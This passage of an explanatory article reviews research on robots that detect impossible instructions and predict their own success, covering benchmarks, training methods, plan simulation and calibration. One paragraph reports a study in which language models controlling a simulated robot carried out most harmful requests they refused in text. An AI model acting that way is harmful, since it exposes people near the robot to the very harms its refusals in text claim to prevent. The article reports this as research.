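| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 82.8% | 5.6% |

ROAM does best, but all the scores are low, partly because the formula multiplies several fractions. GPT-4o made more correct decisions than GPT-3.5 but scored lower, because it travelled more than twice as far inside the room.

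ROAM searched more thoroughly than DUET, and much of its advantage comes from finding the room. Among the runs that reached the room, ROAM's decisions were hardly more reliable. Its two versions were correct in 64% and 66% of these runs, and DUET in about 63%. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the objects are present. The language models tested are older, and newer ones may well do better.

Su and colleagues also examined cases where ROAM wrongly reported that an object was missing. In 55.7% of them, the robot had never reached the right room. Another 31.0% came from problems recognising the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search. A household robot could make the first mistake by searching the utility room and then reporting that there is no blue mug in the kitchen. If the robot also said where it had looked, the person could notice the error.

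### Why learned policies act on impossible orders

In all of these systems, a language model can object before the robot acts. But the same model may behave differently when it controls the movements directly. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18–25% when controlling a simulated robot. However, refusing a harmful order is not the same as recognising an infeasible one.

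Vision-language-action models have a more basic problem, which is that their training data contain few or no examples in which the right response is to hold still and explain why. These models learn which movements follow an instruction mostly from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while software records the images, the instruction and the movements. Nobody can demonstrate how to fetch a mug that the arm cannot reach, so almost all the recorded instructions are ones that the robot can carry out.

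A learned policy may not learn to use the instruction, because people usually record many demonstrations of one task in the same scene. If every picture of a certain cabinet comes with the order to open it, the policy can learn to open the cabinet whenever it is in view. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested this by training a policy on images alone. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a policy that received the instructions.

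They repeated the test with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In three of its four parts, each scene goes with a single task, and the model without instructions succeeded almost as often as the one with them: 90.2% against 97.8%, 99.6% against 98.8%, and 86.0% against 92.0%. In the fourth part, the same scene can go with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, and the model without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time, against 97.4%. So these models can learn to follow instructions, but only if the training data make it necessary.

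Lian and colleagues express this as an inequality from information theory:

*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*)

Here *v* is the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the robot's action. The left side measures how much the action reveals about the instruction when the image is already known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given only the image. If an image of a kitchen always comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too, and the data give the model no reason to make its actions depend on the instruction. If the image comes equally often with two instructions, the right side is one bit, which is enough to tell them apart.

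Their remedy is to reward the model during training for actions that reveal which instruction it received. This raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on four tasks in a simulation that looked quite different from the training data. All four tasks were feasible, so the result does not show that the model would reject an impossible instruction. It is still relevant, because a robot that ignores the word "blue" cannot notice that the blue mug is missing.

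### A failed attempt is not a refusal

A robot that fails at an impossible task may have stopped because of the problem, or it may have tried and missed. Hou and colleagues designed ConflictVLA-Bench to tell these cases apart. They changed the instructions of valid LIBERO tasks to create 1,413 tasks that cannot be done as stated. They then compared each model's run on an impossible task with its run on the valid version, from the same starting state.

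The pairing shows whether the model can do the original task, since a failure means little if the model would have failed anyway. It also provides a normal movement to compare with. If the robot moves almost the same way after the instruction has become impossible, it has probably not responded to the problem.

Often the robots did not fail at all. Across eight models, the success rate fell from between 78.7% and 99.0% on valid tasks to between 22.5% and 77.2% on impossible ones. "Success" on an impossible task means that the robot completed the original task, whatever the new instruction said. If the instruction names a teapot that is not there, for example, the robot might put the usual pan on the stove. The averages for the eight models are:

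| Problem with the instruction | Valid version completed | Original task completed despite the problem |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts itself | 90.5% | 69.9% |
| It names an object that is not there | 89.8% | 64.3% |
| It gives a false spatial relation | 89.7% | 51.0% |
| It asks for something physically impossible | 91.6% | 46.6% |

One model, π0.5, completed 95.0% of the valid tasks in the first row and 93.8% of the contradictory ones, so the contradictions barely changed its completion rate. This would be expected if the model relied more on the scene than on the words, but the benchmark does not establish the cause.

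Hou and colleagues then examined the failures, using only pairs in which the model had completed the valid version. They first measured how far the robot's hand moved towards the original object, as a share of how far it moved in the valid run. For example, if the hand starts 50 cm from a mug and touches it in the valid run, but stops 15 cm short in the impossible one, it has covered 35 of the 50 cm, or 70%. The eight models averaged between 58.6% and 74.1%, so even when the robots failed, they usually went most of the way.

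A second measure is how much smaller the robot's movements became. A robot that held still would score 100%, but the averages were between 13.3% and 37.0%. The researchers also compared the path of the hand during the first 20 actions and found average similarities of 65.3% to 84.5%. On their scale, two paths that stay about 2 cm apart score 80%. Path similarity is weaker evidence than the other two measures because both runs begin in the same position and the arm can't move very far in 20 actions.

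They call this pattern "failed persistence": the robot does not complete the task, but keeps behaving as if it were trying to. OpenVLA completed the fewest impossible tasks, 22.5%, but when it failed, its hand still covered on average 68.7% of the usual distance to the object. A benchmark should therefore not count every failure as a refusal. Not every failure fits the pattern, since the results varied widely from run to run and some robots moved away from the target. The measures also do not show whether a model recognised the problem internally.

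Hou and colleagues added a prompt to make the models check the instruction for false premises and hold back if they found one, but none of the eight models improved on all the measures of movement. With this prompt, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points on impossible tasks, but also by 38.8 points on valid ones. A model trained to turn short commands into movements has probably never seen a prompt like this, and the extra text seems to have disrupted its behaviour in general.

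The benchmark changes the instruction but not the scene, so it has no direct equivalent of the high shelf, where the instruction is ordinary but the task cannot be done.

### Training a policy to object

If the training data contain no impossible orders, one remedy is to add some. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What?* with LLARVA, a vision-language-action model that produces its movements as text and can therefore also learn to reply in words. They used nine simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and closing a jar, with 800 training runs for each.

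The training data included two kinds of false instruction. Some name an object that would be plausible in a similar task, such as a safe when the scene contains only a jar. The model learns to reply that it doesn't see a safe and to ask whether the person means the jar. Others are absurd, such as an order to open the top elephant, and the model learns to say that there is no elephant and stop. About 65% of the training runs contained plausible false instructions, in a tenth of their steps, and about 20% contained absurd ones.

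The original model never objected to a false instruction. The retrained model correctly handled all the plausible false instructions and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones. It succeeded on 42.7% of valid instructions, compared with 38.7% for the original, a difference well within the margin of error. On this evidence, a model can learn to object without becoming worse at its normal work. On individual tasks, the retrained model was better at sweeping dirt into a dustpan (88% against 60%) but worse at putting money in a safe (28% against 40%). With only 25 test scenes per task, these differences may be partly chance.

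The model recognised every false instruction for the jar-closing task, even though it never managed to close the jar. Checking that the named object is present is therefore a separate skill from carrying out the task, and a robot trained this way might correctly confirm that there is a jar and then fail to close it.

The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because the test instructions closely resembled the training instructions. The model can reject a request involving an elephant without using the scene, since none of the nine tasks involves one. The safe is a better test because it is a valid object in one task and missing in others, so the word alone does not give the answer. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are longer and more ambiguous, and that they have not tested the model on a real robot.

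Another limit of the method is that it teaches the model to reject a request only when the named object is missing. The blue mug is in plain view on its shelf, so a model trained on these examples would probably reach for it. To teach the model about reach, engineers would need training scenes in which the object is visible but too high for that particular arm, each paired with a reply that says so. Many of these examples would become wrong if the same model were used on a taller robot.

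## Estimating success by simulating the plan

A robot that recognises every impossible order will still fail at some tasks that are possible. For example, a planner can easily find a way to bring the green mug, but the robot may drop the mug or knock it over. Frasca and Scheutz developed a method that lets a robot estimate, before it moves, how likely a plan is to succeed, which step is most likely to fail and how long the task will take. The method is for robots with an explicit list of actions, and it bases its estimates on the robot's record of how those actions went in the past.

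### What the robot records

Besides its preconditions and operating conditions, each action has success conditions, which are true once it has worked, and failure conditions, which describe the states in which it can leave the world when it has not. For picking up the green mug, the four kinds might look like this:

| Condition | Picking up the green mug |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Robot at counter; mug on counter; hand empty; counter within reach |
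| Operating conditions | Robot stays at counter |
| Success conditions | Robot holds mug; arm raised |
| Failure conditions | Mug still on counter and hand empty, or mug on floor and hand empty |

Whenever the robot performs an action, it notes which preconditions held, what state followed and how long the action took. The estimated probability of success is then a simple proportion:

*P*(Σ | *a*, Π) = (times *a* began with Π true and ended with Σ true) / (times *a* began with Π true)

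Here *a* is the action, Π its preconditions and Σ its success conditions. A robot that has tried to pick up a mug 75 times and succeeded 60 times would estimate its probability of success as 0.80.

An action can have several alternative sets of preconditions, each with its own count of successes and attempts. Suppose the robot succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts on a clear counter and in 15 of 25 on a crowded one. If it can see that the counter is clear, it should ignore the crowded-counter attempts and estimate its chance of success as 0.90 instead of using the average.

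The robot counts outcomes by precondition, which leaves out whatever the action does not depend on. Every attempt to pick up a mug therefore adds to the same record, whether or not the dishwasher is running. Separate records for each complete state of the kitchen would be of little use, because the robot would hardly ever meet the same state twice. Just 20 yes-or-no statements about a kitchen allow more than a million combinations.

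### The green mug plan

For a plain sequence of actions, every step has to succeed, so Frasca and Scheutz multiply the probabilities of the steps:

*P*(plan succeeds) = *P*(Σ₁ | *a*₁, Π₁) × *P*(Σ₂ | *a*₂, Π₂) × … × *P*(Σₙ | *a*ₙ, Πₙ)

Suppose the robot's records give a success probability of 0.95 for going to the counter, 0.80 for grasping the green mug and 0.90 for carrying it to the person. The whole plan then has a success probability of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684. The robot can also estimate where the plan is likely to fail by multiplying the probability of reaching each step by the probability of failing once there.

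| Step | Chance of reaching it | Chance of success once there | Chance that the plan fails here | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the counter | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 s |
| Grasp the mug | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 15 s |
| Carry it to the person | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.076 | 25 s |

Grasping accounts for 60% of all failures and is the step most worth improving. Raising the grasping success rate to 0.90 would let the plan succeed 77% of the time, whereas perfect driving would only raise the figure to 72%. In a long plan, the least reliable step does not always cause the most failures, because the robot may rarely reach it.

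The expected duration of a complete run is the sum of the steps' average times, here 60 seconds. If failed attempts end at the step that went wrong, the average attempt takes about 53 seconds.

The product rule can be misleading when the robot has no records. In *Can You Do This?*, an earlier version of the work, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) assumed a probability of 0.5 for any basic action the robot had never tried. This is reasonable for one action, but the errors multiply over a sequence. In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot performed a dance of seven simple movements, raising its arms and turning its head. If all seven had been new to it, the estimated probability of success would have been 0.5⁷, or less than 1%.

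### Simulating the plan step by step

The calculation above treats a step as either a complete success or the end of the plan. Real steps can go partly wrong without stopping the robot, and the consequences may appear only later. Frasca and Scheutz therefore have the robot simulate the plan many times. The simulation contains no physics. It keeps a list of statements about the world, as a symbolic planner does, and draws the outcome of each action at random according to the recorded frequencies. One run works like this:

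1. Start with the current state and take the first action.
2. Check the action's preconditions against the simulated state. If they do not hold, end the run as a failure.
3. If the action is a basic one, such as closing the gripper, draw a duration and an outcome from the robot's records.
4. If the action is a script made up of smaller actions, such as fetching a mug, apply this procedure to each of them in turn and add up their durations.
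5. Update the simulated state with the outcome, and delete any statement that contradicts it.
6. At the end, return the result, the total duration, the final state and a record of every action.

The estimated probability of success is the share of simulated runs that succeed, and the predicted point of failure is the step at which failed runs most often end. A plan to pick up the blue mug from the high shelf would fail in every run, so its estimated probability of success would be zero, but only a planner can show that no other plan would work.

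Frasca and Scheutz use the example of a robot to explain the advantage of simulation. The robot has to pick up a caddy, a small carrier for parts, drive to the assembly table and put it down there. In one simulated run, the caddy slips out of the gripper. The condition "holding the caddy" is now false, but driving does not require it, so the robot drives to the assembly table with an empty gripper. Putting the caddy down does require it, so the run fails there, two steps after the slip. The final state also shows that the robot is at the assembly table and the caddy is still somewhere else.

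A partial failure may also not matter. Picking up the caddy should leave the arm raised, but no later step in the example has a raised arm as a precondition, so the run can still succeed if the robot holds the caddy with its arm too low. Suppose that after this step the robot is holding the caddy with probability 0.90 and, independently, its arm is raised with probability 0.95. The product rule requires both and gives 0.855 for the step, while the simulation gives 0.90 because only the grip affects the rest of the plan.

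The published pseudocode does not quite match this example. It ends a script as soon as any step reports a failure, so the run would stop when the caddy slipped. The later failure can occur only if the simulation continues with the partial result until it reaches a false precondition.

The step at which a plan fails may also not be the step that caused the failure. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents repeatedly revised a robot's skills. When an arm could not reach its target, it was often because the robot had parked its base in the wrong place two steps earlier. The system attributed the failure to the step where it appeared, and sometimes spent many rounds trying to repair the wrong skill. A robot that predicts a failure at the handover should therefore look back through the simulated run for the step that left its hand empty.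 Otherwise it might tell the person that it has trouble handing things over, when the problem is grasping.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of simulated runs. If the true probability in the model is *p*, an estimate from *K* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*), which is never more than 1/(2√*K*). With 15 runs of the green mug plan, the standard error is 0.12, so one batch could easily contain 8 successes and the next 12. With 10,000 runs it falls to 0.005, and the extra runs take almost no computing time because each one only draws a few random numbers.

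Detailed simulations of a scene take more computation. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a system that tests plans in a learned model of the world, uses 16 simulated draws in its virtual test environments and 24 on a real robot. With 16 draws, the standard error of the estimated success rate can be as high as 0.125. The estimate also becomes too optimistic if the system keeps revising a plan until it does well on the same draws. EMPIRIC therefore retests the best settings it finds for a plan on fresh draws.

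### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities is always correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Writing *S*ᵢ for the success of step *i*, the general rule is:

*P*(all steps succeed) = *P*(*S*₁) × *P*(*S*₂ | *S*₁) × … × *P*(*S*ₙ | *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁)

Frasca and Scheutz instead use a step's success rate when its preconditions hold. This gives the same answer only if the preconditions cover everything earlier steps change that affects later ones.

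Suppose that, in the last step of the green mug plan, three quarters of the robot's successful grasps are firm and the rest are loose, and that it carries the mug safely 98% of the time with a firm grip but only 66% of the time with a loose one. The average success rate for carrying is 0.90, and the overall estimate of 0.684 is correct. But if an engineer had the robot practise the carrying step separately and placed the mug firmly in the gripper each time, the robot would record a success rate of 0.98. It would then predict 0.745 for the whole plan, because its records would contain none of the loose grips that its own grasping produces.

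The effect can be far larger with learned skills. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested pairs of simulated tasks with π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models in the benchmark by Hou and colleagues. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time on their own, but when one skill started straight after another, its success rate averaged 14.2% over 640 trials. Most of the drop came from the arm's position, and returning the arm to its starting pose raised the rate to 82.8%.

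Much of the remaining gap came from objects the first skill had moved. After opening a drawer, the robot failed to push a plate in all ten trials, even with its arm back in the starting pose, because the arm ran into the open drawer. Once the researchers closed the drawer, the robot succeeded in all ten. With the drawer open, the robot still turned on the stove in all ten trials. A robot therefore can't correct its estimates by subtracting a fixed amount for every transition. In the method of Frasca and Scheutz, an engineer could add "drawer closed" to the preconditions for pushing the plate, but somebody would first have to realise the drawer is in the way.

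One remedy is to practise each step from the states in which the previous one ends. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, did this with a simulated arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it. They ran each trained skill 500 times, stored the exact state at every success, and trained the next skill from states chosen at random from these. They also measured how often each skill succeeded within the chain, which are the rates the general rule requires.

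Steps can also depend on each other because they share a hidden cause. Suppose a robot tries again after a failed grasp. If attempts were independent and each had a success rate of 0.80, at least one of two would succeed 96% of the time. But if the first attempt failed because the mug is wet, the second will probably fail as well. A shared cause can also make the product too low. If the gripper always works on four days out of five and is jammed on the fifth, the robot will fetch two mugs on 80% of days, while the product rule gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%.

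Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, acknowledge that they treat the steps as independent only to keep the calculation manageable. Their robot accounts for some hidden causes of failure by keeping separate records for different situations, such as normal operation and a jammed gripper. It compares its most recent actions with each set of records and uses the set that fits best. In one demonstration, the researchers secretly fitted a piece of plastic that stopped the gripper from closing. Before the jam, the robot estimated its chance of grabbing a gearbox top at 0.99. After it failed to grasp a screw, that estimate fell to 0, although it had not tried the gearbox top again. Its estimate for driving to another table stayed at 1.

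In another demonstration, the gripper could close most of the way but not fully. The robot normally prefers fetching a small gear to fetching a large one, with estimates of success of 0.83 and 0.77, but with this fault it chose the large gear, which it could still hold. The method worked because the robot already had records for each kind of fault. It would have had none suitable for a fault it had never experienced.

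### The test in the FetchIt arena

Frasca and Scheutz tested their method on a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. They used the arena from FetchIt!, a 2019 robotics competition. The arena measures 3 m by 3 m, but six tables around the edge leave only about 2 m by 2 m for a robot whose base is 56 cm wide. The robot has to collect two screws, a small gear, a large gear, and the top and bottom of a gearbox. It has to put each part in the right compartment of a caddy, then carry the caddy to an inspection table.

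The robot first practised fetching each object 25 times and then attempted the whole assembly task 25 times. The separate practice matters because a failed assembly attempt gives the robot no experience of the later steps. If every fetch succeeded 90% of the time and each failure ended the attempt, only about 15 of the 25 assembly attempts would reach the sixth part. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* reports an extreme case, a fridge task in which more than half of the attempts failed at the first step and almost none reached the fifth.

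The researchers then asked the robot how well it expected to do at fetching a large gear. It simulated the task 15 times, then carried it out 15 times. Frasca and Scheutz report that it accurately predicted its success rate and correctly identified picking up the gear as the most likely point of failure. They repeated the procedure for the assembly task, with the same number of simulated and real runs. Most failures were similar in simulation and in reality, but the robot also failed in a way it had not predicted, when the motion planner could not find a path for the arm to grasp the caddy for delivery.

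A robot that only counts outcomes cannot predict a kind of failure missing from its records. Twenty successes in 20 attempts give an estimated success rate of 100%, but according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, they are compatible with a true rate as low as 83.2%. A simple correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each action's record, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22, or 95.5%. For an action the robot has never tried, the corrected estimate is one out of two, the same 0.5 that Frasca and colleagues assumed in 2020. This correction would have warned the robot that delivery might fail, but not that the motion planner would be the cause.

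The predictions of time were good for fetching and poor for assembly. Frasca and Scheutz compared the predicted and actual times with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution describes another:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = ∫ *p*(*t*) ln(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the density of the actual times and *q*(*t*) is the density of the predicted times. The divergence is zero if the two densities are identical and has no upper limit. It grows quickly when the actual times often fall where *q*(*t*) is very small.

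The divergence was about 0.3 for fetching and 4.9 for assembly. If the predicted and actual times both followed bell curves of the same width, a divergence of 0.3 would put their averages about 0.8 standard deviations apart, so the curves would overlap a great deal. A divergence of 4.9 would put the averages 3.1 standard deviations apart, and a typical real run would take a time that the simulation almost never produces. The widths may have differed, in which case part of the divergence would come from predicting too narrow a range.

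Frasca and Scheutz attribute the larger figure to the greater number of actions in the assembly task. This is probably part of the explanation, since small errors add up. But the task consists of six fetches and a delivery, and if these seven parts were independent and each had a divergence of 0.3, the total would be at most 2.1. Some parts must therefore have been harder to predict than fetching the large gear, or the parts affected one another. A divergence calculated from 15 runs is also only a rough estimate. The experiment does not show that the robot can predict how long a long task will take.

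### How much fifteen runs can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 real runs, or 80%. The usual way to find which true success rates are compatible with such a result is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as:

(*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With an observed rate *p̂* of 0.8, *n* = 15 runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is about 55% to 93%. A prediction of 80% would match the observed rate exactly, but the robot's true success rate could still be only about 55%.

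Comparing 15 simulated with 15 real runs is weaker still, because both numbers vary by chance. If the simulation produced 12 successes and the real robot 8, the success rates would differ by 27 percentage points. A gap this large would occur about one time in four even if the two underlying rates were the same, according to a standard exact test. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs.

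Only failed runs give evidence about the point of failure, so with 12 successes in 15 runs, that evidence would come from just three runs. The 15 runs may also not be fully independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or an operator, or when the robot runs continuously. In the FetchIt test, one robot did all the runs in one arena and started each task from the same place.

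The experiment therefore shows that the method can produce sensible predictions on a real robot, but Frasca and Scheutz tested only two tasks, which is too few to show how accurate the predictions are in general. Checking whether tasks with a predicted success rate of 80% succeed about 80% of the time would require many tasks with different predictions.

The robot's estimates are also uncertain because they rest on a limited number of practice runs, and simulating the plan more often doesn't change that. If the 0.80 for grasping the green mug comes from 20 successes in 25 attempts, the same formula gives a range of 61% to 91% for the true rate. Even if the figures for driving and carrying are exact, the plan's overall probability of success, estimated at 0.684, could be between 0.52 and 0.78.

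### Known actions in new combinations

Frasca and Scheutz expect the method to work for plans that the robot has never tried, because the robot keeps records for individual actions and their preconditions. Removing all the small gears from the arena does not change the preconditions for fetching a large gear, so the robot can use the same records. A model trained on complete states of the arena would need new training data. A home robot that has practised bringing mugs to the sofa and driving to the desk could estimate how well it would bring a mug to the desk.

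This is also why the robot simulates a plan when somebody asks about it, instead of storing a success rate for every task. Each new attempt at grasping changes the estimate for every plan that includes grasping, and the robot would have to find and update every one of those estimates if it stored them.

The expectation is plausible, but the FetchIt test does not properly check it, because the robot had practised both tasks in the same arena before it made its predictions and so never had to assess a new combination. Zhang and colleagues found that skills which worked well separately often failed in combination, which is a reason for caution. The qualification problem also remains, and Frasca and Scheutz point out an example in their own caddy plan. If a lowered arm interfered with driving, the robot's real performance would suffer, but the simulation would not show this until somebody added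 the raised arm as an operating condition.

The test also assumed a static world. The robot had a map of the arena and the objects' locations, knew the objects' shapes, sizes and colours, and worked in good light with no obstacles in its path. If a household robot learned to grasp mugs on an empty counter, its recorded success rate may be much too high for a counter full of dishes. Recording separate rates for clear and crowded counters would help, but each rate would then be based on fewer attempts. A thin china cup and a heavy mug probably need separate records too, and at 25 attempts each, a household with 40 kinds of object would require 1,000 practice runs.

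Finally, the robot needs actions with explicit preconditions and outcomes. Frasca and Scheutz say that a learned policy could also use their method if the robot learned a model of how each action changes the world, though its estimates would be unreliable in states it had rarely or never encountered. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly multiplies the predicted success probabilities of learned skills, using a learned model to predict the state that each skill leaves for the next. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements has no explicit preconditions to check or outcomes to count.

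## Estimating success for learned policies and unfamiliar conditions

A learned policy has no list of preconditions, so it is hard to tell which of its past attempts resemble the next one. Engineers can keep separate records for clear and crowded counters, but if the policy works directly from camera images, its success might just as well depend on the light, a reflection or the angle of the handle. A success rate recorded in daylight may then be misleading in the evening.

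Researchers have tried to work around this by checking conditions the robot's designers assumed, training a separate model to predict success, and using estimates that some policies learn along with their movements.

### Tracking the designers' assumptions

Robot software tends to work well while its designers' assumptions hold, such as that the camera image is sharp and the gripper closes properly. *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich) argued that a robot can assess itself better if it knows how well its models match the world. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called assumption-alignment tracking. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a real robot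 arm.

The designers list the assumptions and write a small program, a checker, for as many of them as they can. For a robot that fetches mugs, one checker might test whether the image is bright enough and another whether the whole mug is visible. The robot uses the results to predict how long the task will take:

predicted total time = time elapsed + normal remaining time × η

The factor η measures how much longer than normal the rest of the task will take. To estimate it, the robot finds the moments in past runs when the checkers gave results most similar to the current ones, and gives closer matches more weight.

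Suppose bringing the green mug normally takes 60 seconds, the person wants it within 90, and the kitchen is dim. Before moving, the robot finds five similar cases:

| η in the past run | Predicted time now | Weight | Within 90 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66 s | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 72 s | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1.4 | 84 s | 0.20 | Yes |
| 1.8 | 108 s | 0.15 | No |
| 2.5 | 150 s | 0.10 | No |

The estimated probability of success is the total weight of the cases that finish in time, here 0.75.

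Cao and colleagues tested the method on an arm that had to arrange nine coloured blocks within 300 seconds. They recorded 30 runs for the robot to learn from and 30 for the test. In 20 runs of each set, they changed camera settings such as hue and brightness, which could make the robot miss blocks or mistake one for another. The robot estimated clearly lower chances of success from early on in the test runs that later failed.

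In a simulated navigation task, the robot learned from runs in two mazes and made useful predictions in two others. Working with assumptions helps here because a noisy camera image is a similar problem in any maze. But the method takes a lot of work. The self-assessment had over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that moved the robot. Some of this work is avoidable, as Gautam and colleagues found that the sensor checkers alone gave good predictions.

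A more basic objection is that the list will never be complete. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, point out that a sophisticated robot doing complex tasks may rest on a huge number of assumptions, which is the qualification problem again. They propose that the robot also analyse its own model of the decision it faces.

Cao and colleagues add checkers that track progress, such as the number of blocks already in place, which can reveal problems nobody listed. In one run, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for detecting moving objects did not work properly, so the forecast based on assumptions alone remained optimistic. Forecasts that included progress predicted failure after about 30 to 40 seconds. But progress checks can't help before the robot moves.

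All of these robots used conventional software for mapping, planning and control. For a learned policy, engineers could instead list the conditions in which they recorded the training data, such as the camera's position, the lighting and the kinds of mug. These experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Learning to score a proposed movement

A predictor trained on past attempts needs no list of assumptions. *Pre-Manipulation Alignment Prediction with Parallel Deep State-Space and Transformer Models* (Kambara and Sugiura, 2025) describes one that takes a camera image from before the robot moves, the instruction, and the planned path of the robot's hand, including when the gripper opens and closes. It outputs the probability that the movement will carry out the instruction. If the instruction is to put a bottle in a drawer and the path leads to a sponge, the probability should be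 low.

The model was trained on 11,915 recorded attempts and tested on 1,000 others. It predicted the outcome correctly in 80.1% of cases, averaged over five training runs. GPT-4o, given two examples and an image with the path drawn on it, reached 69.4%.

In the run for which Kambara and Sugiura give a breakdown, the model correctly predicted 421 of the 500 successes and 383 of the 500 failures. Suppose a household robot succeeds more often, in 90 of 100 attempts. With the same error rates, the model would warn of about 8 of the 10 failures, but also of about 14 attempts that would have succeeded, so nearly two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

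The test was also easier than real use in two ways. The training and test attempts came from a random split of one collection, so the result is weak evidence of performance in a new kitchen. The "planned" paths came from recordings of attempts the robot had already made, so they may include corrections after something went wrong, which a real plan would not contain. Many learned policies choose their movements a fraction of a second at a time, so they have no complete path to check in advance.

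In 42 of the 100 errors Kambara and Sugiura examined, the model had failed to identify the object the robot would handle. They suggest adding information about the robot's reach. Without that information, the model cannot replace a geometric check on the blue mug.

Another use for a predictor is to choose between several ways of doing a task. A robot that puts a mug down on a crowded counter can hold it by the rim, the handle or the side, and the grip determines where its hand must be at the end. Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Aware Pre-Execution Ranking for Grasp-Conditioned Robotic Placement*, trained a model to compare such options. Its inputs are a 3D scan of the scene with a copy of the object added at its destination, the grasp, the destination, and the object's position relative to the gripper. It estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

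*P*(success) = *P*(a path exists) × *P*(the placement works | a path exists)

The second factor matters because an object can slip on the way or fall over when the gripper releases it. The researchers tested the model in simulated scenes with an average of 204 combinations of grasp and destination. In scenes where at least one combination would work, the model's first choice succeeded 85.8% of the time. A conventional planner that tried every combination and chose the quickest path succeeded 72.8% of the time. The planner took about 256 seconds per scene, and the model took 0.23 seconds.

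The same scores can show that none of the options is likely to work. When the destination was fixed, about half of the test cases had no grasp that would succeed. The model identified 93.7% of these cases and wrongly rejected 5.1% of the others. Because the model scores only the options it is given, a robot should look for other grasps before it reports that the task is impossible.

### Chaining the value estimates of skills

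Some policies learn to estimate success during training. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, often together with a Q-function, which estimates the expected reward for an action in a given state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the probability of success.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses this to assess a sequence of *H* skills:

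*J* = E[*Q*₁(*s*₁, *a*₁) × *Q*₂(*s*₂, *a*₂) × … × *Q*_H(*s*_H, *a*_H)]

Here *s*₁ is the current state, and a learned model predicts the later states. Each *a* stands for the details of an action, such as where to grasp an object. The planner tries many combinations of these details and keeps the one with the highest *J*. Unlike a recorded success rate, the estimate depends on where the objects are and how the robot plans to hold them.

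For example, suppose the robot has to put the green mug on a low shelf with little space above it. Grasping the mug from above succeeds with probability 0.95, but placing it then succeeds with probability 0.30 because the hand hardly fits under the next shelf. Grasping it from the side succeeds with probability 0.85, and placing it then succeeds with probability 0.90. Multiplying the probabilities for each option gives an overall chance of 0.285 for the grasp from above and 0.765 for the grasp from the side. A robot that considers only the next step would still choose the grasp from above.

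In one experiment, a simulated arm had to pull blocks closer with a hook or pack them onto a rack. The thesis compares the method with a planner that tests each candidate plan in the simulator. When both evaluated 1,000 candidates, the best version of the method came close to that planner's success rate and was about 10,000 times faster. Its predicted success rates were also close to the actual ones.

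A later experiment added a language model to propose the sequence of skills. The combined system succeeded in 82% of a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier methods, which judged only the next skill. Judging only the next skill is not enough when, for instance, a block is out of reach and the robot has to grasp a hook at a point from which it can still pull the block closer.

The learned model of how actions change the scene is a simple kind of world model. It predicts a single next state, so it does not represent that a grip may be firm on some attempts and loose on others. It also works with the positions of known objects rather than camera images. A world model that predicts images could in principle forecast how well a vision-language-action model would perform, but errors in the images would build up, and another model would have to judge whether the predicted outcome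 counts as a success.

Vision-language-action models trained only on demonstrations have no Q-function either. Engineers could train one afterwards, but they would need examples of failures as well as successes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose three robots each forecast the same ten tasks. Five are easy, and four of these succeed. The other five are hard, and two succeed. The Brier score measures how far the forecasts are from the outcomes:

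Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast for task *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 for every task always gives 0.25.

| Robot | Forecast for easy tasks | Forecast for hard tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.256 |

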